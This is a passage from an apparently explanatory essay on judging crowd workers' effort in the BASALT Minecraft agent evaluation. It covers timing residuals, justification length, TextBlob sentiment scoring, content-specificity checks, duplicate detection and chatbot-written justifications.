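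Nobody appears to have published such a curve for BASALT, but the experiment would be simple. The page could show workers pairs of videos, one of a human expert and one of the random agent, and hide both after 15, 30, 60 or 120 seconds. If workers then chose the wrong player 40%, 15%, 6% and 5% of the time, respectively, one minute of viewing would be enough for pairs like these. Judgements made after 15 seconds would be little better than guesses even on these easy pairs, and they would be less reliable still on closely matched agents.

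A limit set this way is often lower than one based on the length of the videos, and arguably fairer, because it depends on what workers can do in the time. But it applies only to workers who are trying. Someone who isn't trying can have a recorded time of ten minutes and still know nothing about the videos, so the curve can identify judgements made too quickly to be informed, but it can't show that slower judgements were informed.

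Time limits can also improve the work itself. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), researchers limited the time workers had to judge how relevant documents were to a search. The paper's subtitle refers to "the unexpected benefits" of doing so. If a limit can improve judgements, then either more time doesn't always mean more care, or more care doesn't always mean better answers.

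A time limit might help for several reasons. A worker with a countdown on the screen can't leave the task open in another tab and has less opportunity to get distracted. A limit also keeps long breaks out of the recorded times. It is uncertain whether the result carries over to Minecraft videos. A reader can go straight to the relevant paragraph of a document, but the gate of an animal pen may appear only in the last ten seconds of a video, and a short limit would penalise anyone who watched from the beginning.

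### Comparing each time with the expected time

Most researchers have only the times that workers chose for themselves. They can still allow for differences between workers and between pairs, and then look for judgements that were much faster than expected.

Unusually fast judgements are best flagged using the logarithm of time, because raw times have a long right tail and a few very slow judgements inflate the standard deviation. A common rule is to flag any time more than two standard deviations below the mean. For the BASALT cave task, that cutoff is 300 − 2 × 271 = −242 seconds, so the rule could never flag anyone.

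Taking logarithms of the times reduces the influence of very long ones. The logarithms of task times often approximately follow a bell curve. If they do, a mean m and standard deviation s of the raw times imply a median of m / √(1 + (s/m)²) and a standard deviation on the natural-log scale of √ln(1 + (s/m)²). For the cave, the median is 223 seconds and the log standard deviation is 0.77. Two standard deviations below the median is then 223 × e^(−1.54), or about 48 seconds, which is a possible time.

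The full model is

log t_ij = μ + w_i + d_j + e_ij,

where t_ij is the time that worker i took on pair j, μ is the overall level, w_i is the worker's usual pace, d_j is how long the pair usually takes, and e_ij is the remainder. On a log scale these parts add up, which means that on the ordinary scale they multiply: a slow worker takes, say, twice as long as average on everything. The remainder shows how the actual time compares with the expected time. A value of zero means that they are equal, and −0.69 means that the worker took half as long as expected.

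Suppose that three workers each judge the same five pairs, with these on-task times in seconds:

| | Cave 1 | Cave 2 | Waterfall | Pen | House | Worker's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 66 | 75 | 100 | 125 | 190 | 100 |
| Ben | 115 | 170 | 200 | 230 | 420 | 200 |
| Cleo | 240 | 330 | 400 | 460 | 130 | 330 |
| Typical ratio for the pair | 0.66 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.90 | |

A rough version of the model uses only medians. It divides each worker's times by that worker's median time, then takes the median of these ratios for each pair as the pair's typical ratio. For the house, the ratios are 1.90 for Ana, 2.10 for Ben and 0.39 for Cleo, so the typical ratio is 1.90. A worker's expected time on a pair is the worker's median time multiplied by the pair's typical ratio.

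For Cleo and the house, the expected time is 330 × 1.90 = 627 seconds. The actual time was 130 seconds, about a fifth of that, so the remainder is ln(130/627) = −1.57. Every other judgement in the table took between 13% less and 21% more than its expected time. Cleo's judgement of the house is therefore the one to check, but a fixed cut-off high enough to catch it would also catch four of Ana's five judgements and one of Ben's.

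Medians are useful here because one odd value barely changes them. If the researcher fits the model with means instead, Cleo's 130 seconds lowers both Cleo's expected pace and the expected time for the house. In a table this size, that would hide almost half of the shortfall on the log scale. The problem shrinks as the number of judgements grows.

Real data are seldom so complete. In BASALT, 17 players on about eleven seeds give nearly 1,500 possible pairs of videos per task, but each task received only 682 to 914 valid judgements. Most pairs therefore came up once or not at all, and one judgement can't show how long a pair usually takes. The solution is to replace d_j with measurable quantities, such as the task, the lengths of the two videos and, to allow for practice, the number of judgements the worker had already made.

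Workers with few judgements cause a similar difficulty, because three or four timings are a poor guide to someone's usual pace. A mixed model, which most statistical packages can fit, deals with this by moving each worker's estimated pace towards the average of all workers. The fewer judgements a worker has given, the further the model moves the estimate.

Unusually high remainders deserve less attention. If the times come from the platform's clock, high remainders mostly reflect queues and interruptions. Even on-task time can't distinguish a worker who studied closely from one who left the room while a video played, so giving such judgements extra weight would be unwise.

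Remainders can only identify judgements that are unusual for the worker, so they miss a worker who is careless every time. Ana's remainders are all close to zero because the model's estimate of Ana's normal pace is 100 seconds, but an expert and a habitually careless worker could both have that pace. To check Ana, the researcher has to compare the times themselves with the length of the videos. If the two house videos lasted eight minutes each, Ana could not have watched them in full at normal speed in 190 seconds, however ordinary that time looks beside Ana's others.

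## Reading the length of a justification

Effort is one of several influences on the length of a justification, and in the BASALT data these influences are hard to tell apart. Length can still suggest effort, because typing 300 characters about two Minecraft players takes more work than typing 100. Recorded time is different because it increases even when a worker is idle, whereas a justification has to be produced.

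### Lengths in the BASALT data

According to Milani and colleagues, workers on average wrote about twice the 100-character minimum:

| Task | Mean characters (± standard error) | Mean words (± standard error) | Implied standard deviation (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 210.5 ± 3.8 | 38.7 ± 0.7 | 103 |
| Make a waterfall | 218.0 ± 4.2 | 38.8 ± 0.8 | 109 |
| Build an animal pen | 197.8 ± 3.2 | 35.9 ± 0.6 | 97 |
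| Build a village house | 205.7 ± 4.2 | 36.8 ± 0.8 | 114 |

Workers' justifications were about three words shorter for pens than for caves or waterfalls. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02 in each case), although the test doesn't account for many texts coming from the same worker. It is almost meaningless for a single text, because lengths vary so much within each task that a waterfall justification picked at random would be longer than a pen justification only about 55% of the time.

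Besides the overlap with the specific questions on the pen form, Milani and colleagues suggest that reasons may be easier to express on the simpler tasks. Draws may also explain the shorter justifications, since they were more common on pens and houses, and a reason like "neither player built a pen" needs little elaboration. All of these explanations fit the data, which cover only four tasks.

Lower effort could also explain this result. Software assigned the tasks, so lazier workers are unlikely to have gravitated to the pens, but the same workers may have tried less hard on a longer form. Judging times don't resolve the question, because workers took longest over the houses yet wrote less about them than about the caves. If time and length both tracked effort, they should at least rank the tasks in a similar order.

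Researchers could use the public data to test the draw explanation by comparing the length of justifications for draws and for other answers on the same task. Comparing each justification only with others by the same worker would also control for some workers being wordier than others. But neither analysis could show that a worker wrote less because they tried less, since the data contain no separate record of effort and no known right answers.

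The lengths by player raise a similar problem:

| Player | Skill rating (higher is better) | Mean words in judgements involving this player |
|---|---|---|
| Better human expert | 2.43 | 38.9 |
| Other human expert | 2.17 | 37.5 |
| GoUp, the winning agent | 0.73 | 38.7 |
| UniTeam, the runner-up | 0.13 | 36.4 |
| Simple imitation agent | −0.32 | 36.3 |
| Random agent | −1.35 | 35.4 |

Milani and colleagues suggest that obvious differences need less explaining, because anyone can see that the random agent is bad and the humans are good. This fits the short justifications for the random agent, but those for the humans were among the longest. A better explanation may be that skilled players give workers more to write about. When a player builds a pen, workers can comment on its location, its gate and how the player led animals inside, but they can say little about an agent that walks into a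 wall for five minutes.

Much of the difference between these averages may be due to chance, however. Each average has a standard error of about one word, so chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.5 words between the highest and lowest of the six. The actual gap is 3.5 words, which Milani and colleagues call relatively small.

### Asking for a justification

Having to give a reason might improve a judgement even if the length of the reason means nothing. McDonnell and colleagues reported evidence of this in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), and Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues gave a fuller account in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020).

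MTurk workers read a description of what someone was searching for, looked at a web page and rated its relevance on a four-point scale. In one version of the task they gave only the rating, and in another they also pasted in a "rationale", a two- or three-sentence excerpt from the page that supported their rating. Five workers rated each of 700 pages in each version. The researchers took the correct answers from the expert judges of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines. They did not screen workers or use gold items, and they paid five cents per rating in both versions.

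| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| One worker correct (relevant or not) | 65% | 80% |
| Majority of five workers correct | 84% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (1 = perfect, 0 = chance) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time, experienced workers | 27 s | 29 s |

The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated these figures, so the gain came from asking for excerpts, not from reading them. They had expected this because finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer is about as much work as doing the task honestly, and because a worker who has to supply evidence may expect someone to check it. Reading the excerpts helped further. Accuracy rose from 80% to 85% when a second worker saw the first worker's rating and excerpt and could change the rating.

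The extra two seconds apply only to workers who had completed at least 20 tasks. They were 8% of the workers but supplied about half of the judgements. They too were much slower at first, and their times fell more gradually when they had to find an excerpt. Marking such excerpts doubled the time annotators took in the 2007 study by Zaidan and colleagues that introduced them. Typing also takes longer than pasting. At 40 words a minute, typing an average BASALT justification takes almost a minute, about a sixth of the average judging time.

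It is less certain that requiring excerpts made workers more careful. Both versions paid the same, so workers who disliked the extra step could skip that version, and those who stayed may have been more conscientious to begin with. A difference in experience does not explain the gain in accuracy. In the data that were not later lost, experienced workers did about three quarters of the work in both versions, and both experienced and inexperienced workers were more accurate when they had to give an excerpt. Which explanation is right matters more to a researcher who wants to read the text as a sign of effort than to one who only wants better data.

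The results may not carry over to BASALT, where workers wrote in their own words. Kutlu and colleagues cite two studies of free-text justifications with less encouraging results. Chang and colleagues (2017) found that asking workers for justifications did not by itself make image labels more accurate. Drapeau and colleagues (2016) had workers justify their answers and then reconsider them after reading an opposing argument. This generally improved accuracy, but spending the same money on more judgements improved it further.

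For video, workers could mark the few seconds that decided their judgement, much as they would copy an excerpt from a text. This would be quick, and a researcher could check it by watching the clip, but it would work badly for failures. In the web-page experiment, workers could show that a page was relevant by quoting one passage, but they couldn't show that a whole page was irrelevant this way. Some workers who rated a page as irrelevant entered "N/A" as their excerpt, which was a fair answer. Someone who has watched two agents fail to build a pen also has no single moment that proves the failure, so a short justification is to be expected even from a careful worker.

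An unusual reason can still be a good one. Kutlu and colleagues tried discarding ratings whose excerpts did not resemble those of other workers, which raised the accuracy of five-worker majorities from 92% to 96%. Some of the same researchers tried this on a different set of judgements in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), and accuracy fell. They also used the excerpts to examine disagreements between the crowd and the TREC judges. Many of the crowd's answers were reasonable, and in many cases the experts had made the mistake.

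Researchers can ask for reasons on only some items. For the dataset of preferences between AI responses in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators justified 28% of their choices. The researchers audited those justifications and removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor ones. If the text box appears on an unpredictable share of items, and only after the worker has chosen, workers may have to defend any choice but type about a quarter as much as if they justified every one. However, most judgements then have no justification length to analyse.

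### Longer text and better judgements

In the rationale experiments, how much workers wrote depended on the instructions. When Kutlu and colleagues gave no guidance in early trials, workers tended to write too little to be useful. The experiments' instructions asked everyone for about the same amount, so the results do not show whether workers who write more judge better.

*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2021), the COVID-19 study whose workers got faster with practice, is slightly more relevant to the question. Workers had to search the web for evidence on each statement, give the URL of the page they relied on and justify their verdict in at least 15 words. The researchers then checked whether each justification contained text copied from that page.

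Nearly half of the justifications (48%) contained only copied text, 42% contained only the worker's own words, and 6% contained both. The remaining 4% came from elsewhere, such as the task instructions. Verdicts with copied text were slightly closer to those of professional fact-checkers than verdicts without it (0.640 against 0.600, where 1 is a perfect match). Verdicts were about equally close whether or not workers had added their own words (0.624 against 0.621).

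Nearly all workers either always copied or always wrote their own text, so the comparison is mostly between two groups of about 50 people. A gap of 0.04 could easily be due to who happened to be in each group. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) extends the analysis to three later rounds of the same task with new workers, and the differences are again small.

The results of Roitero and colleagues count against using length as a sign of effort, though they did not test length itself. A worker who pastes a paragraph can produce a long justification with less typing than one who writes a single original sentence. Yet the workers who pasted did no worse, perhaps because most of the effort went into finding the right page. A researcher who used length to measure typing effort would have credited half the workers with typing they didn't do. Rejecting all pasted text would have discarded judgements that were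 at least as good as the others. Pasted text is more suspicious in BASALT, where there was no web page to copy from.

People can also write more without writing better. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found this in an experiment on Prolific, reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. They paid 208 people to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of everyday scenes. They told about half, chosen at random, that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and told the others that a person would. The grader scored each caption on how interesting, effortful and accurate it was, and a caption in the top 30% for its photograph earned a dollar.

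People who expected an AI grader wrote more than people who expected a human one, averaging 251 characters against 229, or 28% of a standard deviation more. They also spent less time on each caption, 85 seconds against 94. ChatGPT and human graders both scored every caption, whichever grader its writer had expected. Both gave lower scores to captions written for an AI than to captions of the same length written for a human, by between 12% and 20% of a standard deviation depending on the measure.

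Before the adjustment for length, the human graders scored the captions written for an AI slightly higher, at 5.07 out of 9 against 4.97. But the graders also gave about one extra point for every additional 100 characters. These captions were 22 characters longer, which should have added about 0.22 points, yet they scored only 0.10 higher. Their extra length had therefore hidden a drop in quality of about 0.12 points.

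Part of the extra length came from pasting. People pasted text into 20% of captions when they expected an AI grader and 10% when they expected a person, and captions with pasted text were longer. Some of that text probably came from a language model. But captions without pasted text were also longer when people expected an AI grader.

The experiment gives a reason not to reward length. Longer captions got better marks overall, but the group that wrote more did not write better captions for their length. A bonus for justifications of over 200 characters would probably bring in more of them, but their length would be a weaker sign of care, because workers would be writing to reach 200. Telling workers that software will screen their text might have a similar effect, even without a bonus.

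Length is probably a weaker sign of quality for judgements than for captions, although the experiment did not test this. More detail can improve a caption, especially when "effortful" is one of the criteria. A justification accompanies a choice, however, and a worker can write 350 characters of accurate description and still choose wrongly.

Short text can also be underrated. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage?* reports that reviews by Amazon customers who receive free products are more coherent than ordinary reviews and contain more relevant detail, although earlier research had judged them poorly written by their length and word complexity.

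### Checking lengths in practice

A minimum length leads workers to pad short justifications. A histogram of lengths in 20-character bands shows how common this is. If 40% of justifications fall in the first band above the minimum and 10% in the next, many workers are stopping as soon as they reach the minimum.

Milani and colleagues don't report the distribution for BASALT, but their figures give some idea of it. The average text was 107 characters above the minimum, and the standard deviation was about the same, as it would be for an exponential curve, which is highest at the minimum and falls smoothly from there. Such a curve would put 17% of texts between 100 and 120 characters and 14% in the next band, only a slight pile-up near the minimum. The paper also prints four justifications drawn at random, one per task, with 106, 111, 117 and 187 characters. Three of the four fall in the first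 band, which is more than the curve would predict, but four texts are far too few to rely on. The data are public, so anyone could plot the actual distribution in a few minutes.

Even when many justifications have similar lengths, their length doesn't show which workers were careless. The 111-character justification is vague enough to fit almost any pair, but in the 117-character one the worker points out a specific fault, that the player built a house from the wrong type of block.

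Suppose 100 of 1,000 judgements are careless, and half of the careless judgements and a fifth of the careful ones have justifications under 120 characters. There are then 50 short justifications from careless judgements and 180 from careful ones. Only 22% of the short justifications come from careless judgements, although a careless judgement is two and a half times as likely to have one. Rejecting every judgement with a short justification would remove 180 careful judgements and leave half of the careless ones in the data.

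Comparing workers with their own usual length avoids penalising people who are always brief. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cleo, whose judging times appeared earlier, wrote justifications of these lengths for the same five pairs, on a form with a 100-character minimum:

| | Cave 1 | Cave 2 | Waterfall | Pen | House | Worker's median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 104 | 102 | 109 | 103 | 106 | 104 |
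| Ben | 168 | 112 | 190 | 175 | 181 | 175 |
| Cleo | 295 | 180 | 340 | 310 | 118 | 295 |
| Typical ratio for the pair | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.02 | |

A fixed limit of 120 characters would flag seven of the 15 texts, including all of Ana's. The method used for times flags only one, Cleo's text on the house. Its expected length is 295 × 1.02, or about 301 characters, but it has only 118. Ben and Ana wrote their usual amount about the same two videos, so the pair was probably not the reason Cleo wrote so little. On the second cave, Ben and Cleo both wrote about 40% less than usual, which suggests there was little to say about that pair.

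Cleo also judged the house much faster than expected, in 130 seconds instead of 627. The two signals overlap because a shorter text takes less time to type, but only slightly here. At 40 words a minute, typing the missing 183 characters would have taken about 50 seconds, a tenth of the time difference. Cleo may have hurried, or may have seen one player make an early mistake that settled the question and needed only a sentence to describe. Someone has to read the text and watch the videos to find out.

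Within-worker comparison can't detect a careless judgement by Ana. She always writes about 104 characters and has no room to write less, so a careless judgement would look like all her others. The comparison is only useful for people who normally write well above the minimum, and a high minimum leaves fewer of them. A researcher who plans to analyse length would do better to set a low minimum, or to let workers submit a shorter text after a reminder, and accept that some justifications will be very brief.

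## Reading the sentiment and content of a justification

A character count doesn't measure a justification's tone or content. Software can score tone with almost no work, and Milani and colleagues did so for the BASALT justifications. But tone closely followed the agents' performance, so it is of little use as a sign of effort. Checking the content takes more work and gives better evidence of whether the worker watched the videos.

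### How a word list turns text into a score

Milani and colleagues used TextBlob, a free software package, to label each justification positive, neutral or negative. TextBlob's *Advanced Usage* describes two methods, a default that looks words up in a list and a classifier trained on film reviews. Milani and colleagues do not say which they used, but it was probably the word list, because the classifier has no neutral label.

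Moro's *Counting Feeling* traces the list to Tom De Smedt and Walter Daelemans, who took the most frequent adjectives from online book reviews and scored them by hand or had software infer a score from related words. The list has nearly 3,000 words, each with a score between −1 and +1. In Debian's public copy, *en-sentiment.xml*, "best" has +1, "better" +0.5, "robotic" −0.1 and "bad" −0.7. Some words have several entries for different senses, and TextBlob averages them. "Beautiful" has entries of 0.7 and 1.0, so it counts as 0.85.

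A text's score is the average score of its listed words. *How to calculate sentiment value in TextBlob library?* reproduces the code, which also applies a few rules. An exclamation mark raises the score of the word before it by a quarter. "Not", "no" or "never" multiplies the score of the next listed word by −0.5, unless an unlisted word of two or more letters comes between them.

In an invented example, a worker writes, "The right player did not make a beautiful waterfall. The other player walked into lava." Both players failed, and the worker praises neither.

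| Word | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| right | +0.29 | Average of 14 senses, eight of which count as praise |
| beautiful | +0.85 | "Make" comes between "not" and "beautiful" and cancels the negation |
| other | −0.13 | Listed as slightly negative |
| All other words | none | Not in the list |

The average of the three is +0.34, so the text counts as positive. If the worker had written "What the right player made was not a beautiful waterfall", the negation would have applied to "beautiful", because only the one-letter word "a" separates it from "not". "Beautiful" would then count as −0.43 and the text would score −0.09, which changes the label from positive to negative even though the meaning is the same.

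Walking into lava is about the worst thing a Minecraft player can do, but mentioning it in a justification has no effect on the sentiment score. In one real BASALT justification, a worker wrote that the left player "went AFK", gamers' shorthand for leaving the keyboard. A list of adjectives from book reviews is unlikely to include that term either. Researchers can add such words themselves. *Update TextBlob Sentiment Lexicon* did so when the list lacked several words that its project needed.

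Comparisons are also a problem because TextBlob gives a single score to a text about two players. "The right player built the best pen and the other was bad" and "The right player was bad and the other built the best pen" both score +0.12. Moro found the same problem with "I love those who hate me" and "I hate those who love me", which both score −0.15.

The BASALT form also encouraged workers to use words that TextBlob counts as praise, because it labelled the players "left" and "right" and the question was which one was "better". "The right player was better" scores +0.39 but only repeats the vote. A worker who has watched nothing can write that sentence and will probably score higher than one who has watched closely and lists both players' faults.

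### Tone followed the agents' performance

The BASALT paper reports the sentiment figures twice, and the two versions differ. The main text has the neutral and negative shares the wrong way round for the cave task and for all six of the players it covers. The appendix has them in the right order:

| Task | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| Make a waterfall | 76% | 7% | 17% |
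| Build an animal pen | 57% | 11% | 32% |
| Build a village house | 63% | 10% | 28% |

| Player in the comparison | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better human expert | 92% | 3% | 5% |
| Other human expert | 92% | 2% | 6% |
| GoUp, the winning agent | 74% | 8% | 19% |
| UniTeam, the runner-up | 66% | 9% | 25% |
| Simple imitation agent | 65% | 9% | 26% |
| Random agent | 63% | 8% | 28% |

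A statistical test in the paper confirms the appendix's figures for the cave task. Milani and colleagues compared the cave and waterfall texts with a chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of counts are from having the same mix. The appendix shares correspond to 575 positive, 48 neutral and 99 negative texts for caves, and 519, 50 and 113 for waterfalls. If the mix were the same, the cave task would have 1,094 × 722 / 1,404, or about 563, positive texts. For each of the six counts, the test squares the difference between the actual and expected count and divides it by the expected count. The results add up to 2.69, which matches the published value. With the main text's order for caves, the total would be about 44.

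The test can't show which column order is correct for the players, because swapping the two columns in every row gives the same result. But on the three tasks where both versions agree, negative texts clearly outnumber neutral ones, as they do in the appendix's figures for the players. The error matters most for the random agent. The main text implies that 8% of the texts about its comparisons were negative, but the share was 28%.

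Milani and colleagues also state that the figures for players cover only the 394 comparisons among these six, but that can't be right. Counts of 337 texts for the random agent, 284 for one human expert and 243 for the other reproduce the published percentages and test results. These counts add up to 864, but 394 comparisons with two players each allow a total of at most 788. The figures probably cover each player's comparisons with all opponents.

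Tone depends heavily on which players appeared. The share of positive justifications falls in the order of the players' skill ratings, from 92% for the better human expert to 63% for the random agent. Workers did not choose their pairs and could not know in advance whether a human expert would appear, so they had little opportunity to take more care over some players than others. The simplest explanation is that workers found more to praise in the human experts' play. The random agent's 63% is consistent with this, because each justification covers both players and the random agent's opponent usually did better.

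Differences between tasks also suggest that sentiment reflects the players' performance rather than the workers' care. Justifications were more positive for the cave and waterfall tasks, which human demonstrators finished quickly, than for the pen and house tasks. Milani and colleagues suggest that workers had successes to write about on the easier tasks, while both agents had faults on the harder ones. Workers also answered "draw" more often on the pen and house tasks, frequently because both players had failed. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between players because workers' care may also have varied between tasks, for example if they tired of a longer form.

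There could still be a small link between tone and care among texts about the same pair. But a researcher who ranked workers by sentiment would mostly be ranking them by the videos they happened to get.

### Were the workers being kind?

Positive justifications outnumbered negative ones for every task and every player, although most agents did badly. Milani and colleagues suggest social influence as a reason, since the workers knew that the players were competing for a ranking and may have been generous. TextBlob's positive scores for "right" and "better" could produce the same pattern even if the workers were not being generous.

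Anyone can test the second explanation on the public data by deleting those two words and scoring the texts again. About 68% of all the justifications were scored as positive. If that share fell to 45% after the deletion, much of the apparent kindness would come from how the software scores those words.

Testing for kindness would need a new experiment. The researcher could tell a random half of the workers that the entrants will read their comments, and tell the rest that the entrants will not see them. If the first group wrote more warmly about the same videos, social influence would be a good explanation. Human raters should judge the tone, since TextBlob might miss polite phrasing such as "not quite there yet".

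Even then, kindness would explain little of the gap between players, because workers would have had to be much kinder to the two human experts, even though the experts needed kindness least.

### Two narrow uses for tone

Tone can help to find texts that contradict the vote, such as when a worker votes for the player on the right but writes only bad things about that player. One score for the whole text can't show this, so the researcher has to score the passages about each player separately. The researcher also has to replace "left" and "right" with neutral names first, or the word "right" will make "the right player did nothing" count as praise. Many of the contradictions will be misclicks by workers who watched carefully.

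It can also help to look for workers whose tone never varies. If 68% of justifications are positive and each is independent of the others, about 2% of workers will write ten positive ones in a row by chance, but only about one in 2,200 will write twenty. A long run may come from a careful worker who begins every justification with "was better because", so it is only a reason to read what that worker wrote.

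### Does the text describe these videos?

Cleo's judgement of the village house, in the example used for times and lengths, was unusually quick and came with only 118 characters of text. Here are two texts of exactly that length:

- "The left player tore down a villager's house in the first minute. The right one built four walls and caused no damage."
- "The right player was better at the task and did what was asked, while the left player was not as good at doing it all."

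The first justification explains why Cleo needed so little time, and anyone can verify it by watching one minute of video. The second would fit any pair in which the right player won. It does not prove that Cleo was careless, but it does not reduce the suspicion either.

A specific claim is good evidence that a worker watched the video, because a worker who hasn't watched it is unlikely to guess the claim. In Milani and colleagues' printed waterfall justification, the worker notes that the left player "couldn't even manage to climb the side of a mountain". Milani and colleagues take their four examples as signs that the workers knew Minecraft and the task requirements. That is a lower standard than showing that they watched the videos, since workers could learn the requirements from the task description alone.

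To measure how specific a worker's justifications are, a researcher can show a reader one justification and two pairs of videos from the same task, one pair that the worker judged and one that the worker didn't. The reader has to pick the pair that the justification was written about. If readers pick correctly only about half the time, the worker's justifications contain nothing particular to the videos. This test takes a lot of viewing, so it makes sense mainly for workers whose effort is already in doubt.

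Language models can do a rougher check on every text. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of people's choices between AI responses, used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about what each justification discussed, including factors outside the dataset's own rating criteria. Factors closely related to those criteria came up in 90.1% of justifications, style in 5.9%, and sycophancy, meaning similarity to the user's prompt, in 1.4%. For Minecraft, a model could check whether the text mentions a gate, an animal or damage to the village.

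The researchers took these shares as a sign that annotators had followed the guidance to focus on substance. They may have, but people can also choose for one reason and then write down the approved one. Mentioning a gate is weak evidence for the same reason, because every worker knows from the form that gates matter, but a specific detail such as "The gate opened into the wall of the house" is much harder to invent.

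Specific content also gives researchers a reason to keep an unusual vote. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (2025) had three to five annotators judge each item and explain their choice in a sentence or two, but its outlier filter used only the strength of their preferences, keeping the three annotations that agreed most. A similar filter for BASALT would drop the vote of the one worker who noticed the demolished house and keep the votes of those who missed it.

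### Does the text fit the vote?

People are very good at telling which response someone preferred from their explanation. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared AI responses in seven languages and explained each choice. Other readers saw 75 of these explanations without the responses and correctly identified the writer's preference for 99% of them. The annotators who wrote the explanations were paid by the hour and had their work reviewed, so hurried crowd workers may well write less clearly.

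Software is less accurate than people at inferring an annotator's verdict from the explanation. Mikhailov and colleagues used an entailment model, a language model that estimates whether one statement follows from another, to see which verdict followed from each explanation. It recovered the annotator's choice 81–88% of the time in six of the languages, but only 56% in Yoruba. People could recover almost all of the choices they were tested on, so most of the errors probably came from the software.

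A model that classifies 83% of texts correctly would produce many false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 justifications contradict the vote, it would flag about 17 of them, along with some 170 that fit the vote. A researcher could read the roughly 190 flagged texts in an afternoon, but should not reject them automatically.

Agreement between text and vote is also weak evidence that the vote is right. Mikhailov and colleagues had AI models judge the same responses and explain their verdicts. When a model's verdict differed from the human one, readers could recover the model's verdict from 87% of its explanations and the human verdict from only 2%, so most of the explanations fitted a wrong answer. A crowd worker who clicks "left" without looking and types "the left player did everything better" would also pass a check that the text matches the vote.

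The reasons themselves were more revealing. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how far the points in the human explanations followed from those in the AI model's, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 36–39 when the model's verdict matched the human one and 21–23 when it did not. Comparing a worker's reason with others' reasons may therefore catch errors that comparing it with the worker's own vote cannot, although a reason nobody else thought of may still be good.

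BASALT's specific questions allow a similar comparison within a single form. If a worker writes that the right-hand player made a waterfall but leaves the box for it unticked, one of the two answers is wrong. Even if the vote is consistent with both answers, the contradiction suggests haste.

### Does the worker repeat the same text?

Duplicates are the easiest of these problems to find, and they were one reason the organisers removed 417 judgements. Searching for exact matches catches only workers who paste without editing. Software can find near-copies by dividing the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words that appear in either. "The right player built a pen with a gate" and "The left player built a pen with a gate" share seven of nine words, or 78%. A worker may paste one sentence and change only the side, so it helps to replace "left" and "right" with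 the same word first, which raises the overlap here to 100%.

A worker may honestly repeat the same text when agents keep failing in the same way, so the researcher should check the videos before drawing a conclusion. Ten copies of "built a pen with a gate" are suspicious if the same worker answered the specific questions by reporting no gate for four of those players.

### Scoring free text without known answers

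Some researchers have tried to score whole texts automatically. *Transparent Reference-free Automated Evaluation of Open-Ended User Survey Responses* (An, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that filters out gibberish and then scores survey answers for effort, relevance and completeness, without needing a reference answer. Commercial services offer similar checks, such as ReDem's *open ended score*, which covers relevance, informativeness and duplication. An effort score based on text alone still reflects how the text looks, because the software has no data on what the worker did.

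A method called AQER uses the other workers' answers as the standard. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* (2025) describes how it works:

1. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, arranged so that answers with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. The software averages all the answers to a question, which gives an artificial "exemplary" answer.
3. It scores each worker by how close their answers are, on average, to the exemplary ones.
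4. It recalculates the exemplary answers with more weight on the workers who scored well, and repeats the last two steps until the scores settle.

The researchers tested AQER on two groups of 40 Prolific workers, who each read two short Wikipedia passages and answered 15 questions. Two people graded every answer by hand. AQER's scores for the workers correlated with the human grades at 0.950 in one group and 0.915 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. The best rival methods, which included asking a language model to grade the answers, reached 0.901 and 0.793. Most of AQER's accuracy came from the averaging, since it still reached 0.939 and 0.898 without the reweighting.

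These are excellent results for grading workers, but they concern 15 answers at a time and do not show that AQER can pick out a single bad one. The grades also measured correctness, so a worker could have scored low because they hurried or because they found the passage difficult. If most workers make the same mistake, the exemplary answer will contain it.

The method would be much harder to use on BASALT. AQER had 40 answers to each question, while most possible pairs of BASALT videos came up once or not at all. A question about why NASA chose one route for a spacecraft also has one right answer, whereas two careful workers can prefer the same house for different reasons. Their texts might be far apart, and a vague text that gives no particular reason could be closer to the average than either of them. A researcher who wanted to use the method would need many workers to judge the same few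 pairs, and should first check that it does not favour vague texts.

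## Checking whether the worker wrote the justification

The length and content of a justification are evidence of effort only if the worker wrote it. A worker who has glanced at two pen videos can paste the task description into a chatbot, add that the right-hand player won, and get 300 fluent characters about fences and gates within seconds. If the worker also pastes in the answers to the specific questions, the text will agree with them and pass a check for contradictions. The chatbot may also invent a plausible detail, such as a gate that opens the wrong way, which a reader can only catch by watching the video. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when the BASALT evaluation had just begun, so such text is probably rare in its data, but anyone repeating the evaluation today would have to allow for it.

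Recorded time becomes harder to interpret too. A worker can paste a text and submit at once, but consulting a chatbot also takes time, and a worker can leave the page open until the time looks plausible. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that people suspected of using a model took a median of 607 seconds over a short survey, against 372 for everyone else, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). But *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 of the 44 researchers who had seen model-written answers mentioned unusually fast completion when asked how they had recognised them. A minimum time would catch only the model users who submit quickly.

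### How common model-written answers are

The earliest estimates of how many crowd workers use language models come from summarising research abstracts, a task that suits chatbots very well. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of MTurk workers used a model for it. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then put the share at about a third of 168 workers on Prolific.

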